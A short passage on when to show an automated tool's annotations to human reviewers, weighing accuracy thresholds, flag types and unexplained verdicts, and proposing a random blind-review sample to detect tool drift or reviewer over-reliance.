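Showing annotations immediately therefore makes sense when the tool is right often enough to pass the break-even rule and the reviewer can check its claims quickly. The case is stronger for annotations that flag a problem than for those that say nothing is wrong, especially where a missed problem does much more damage than a wrong flag. It is weakest for verdicts given without reasons by a model similar to the reviewer.

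A team that shows annotations can also send a small random share of items, perhaps one in 20, through blind review. If the tool gets worse or the reviewer begins to copy it, the team can detect the change by comparing the blind and annotated verdicts on those items.
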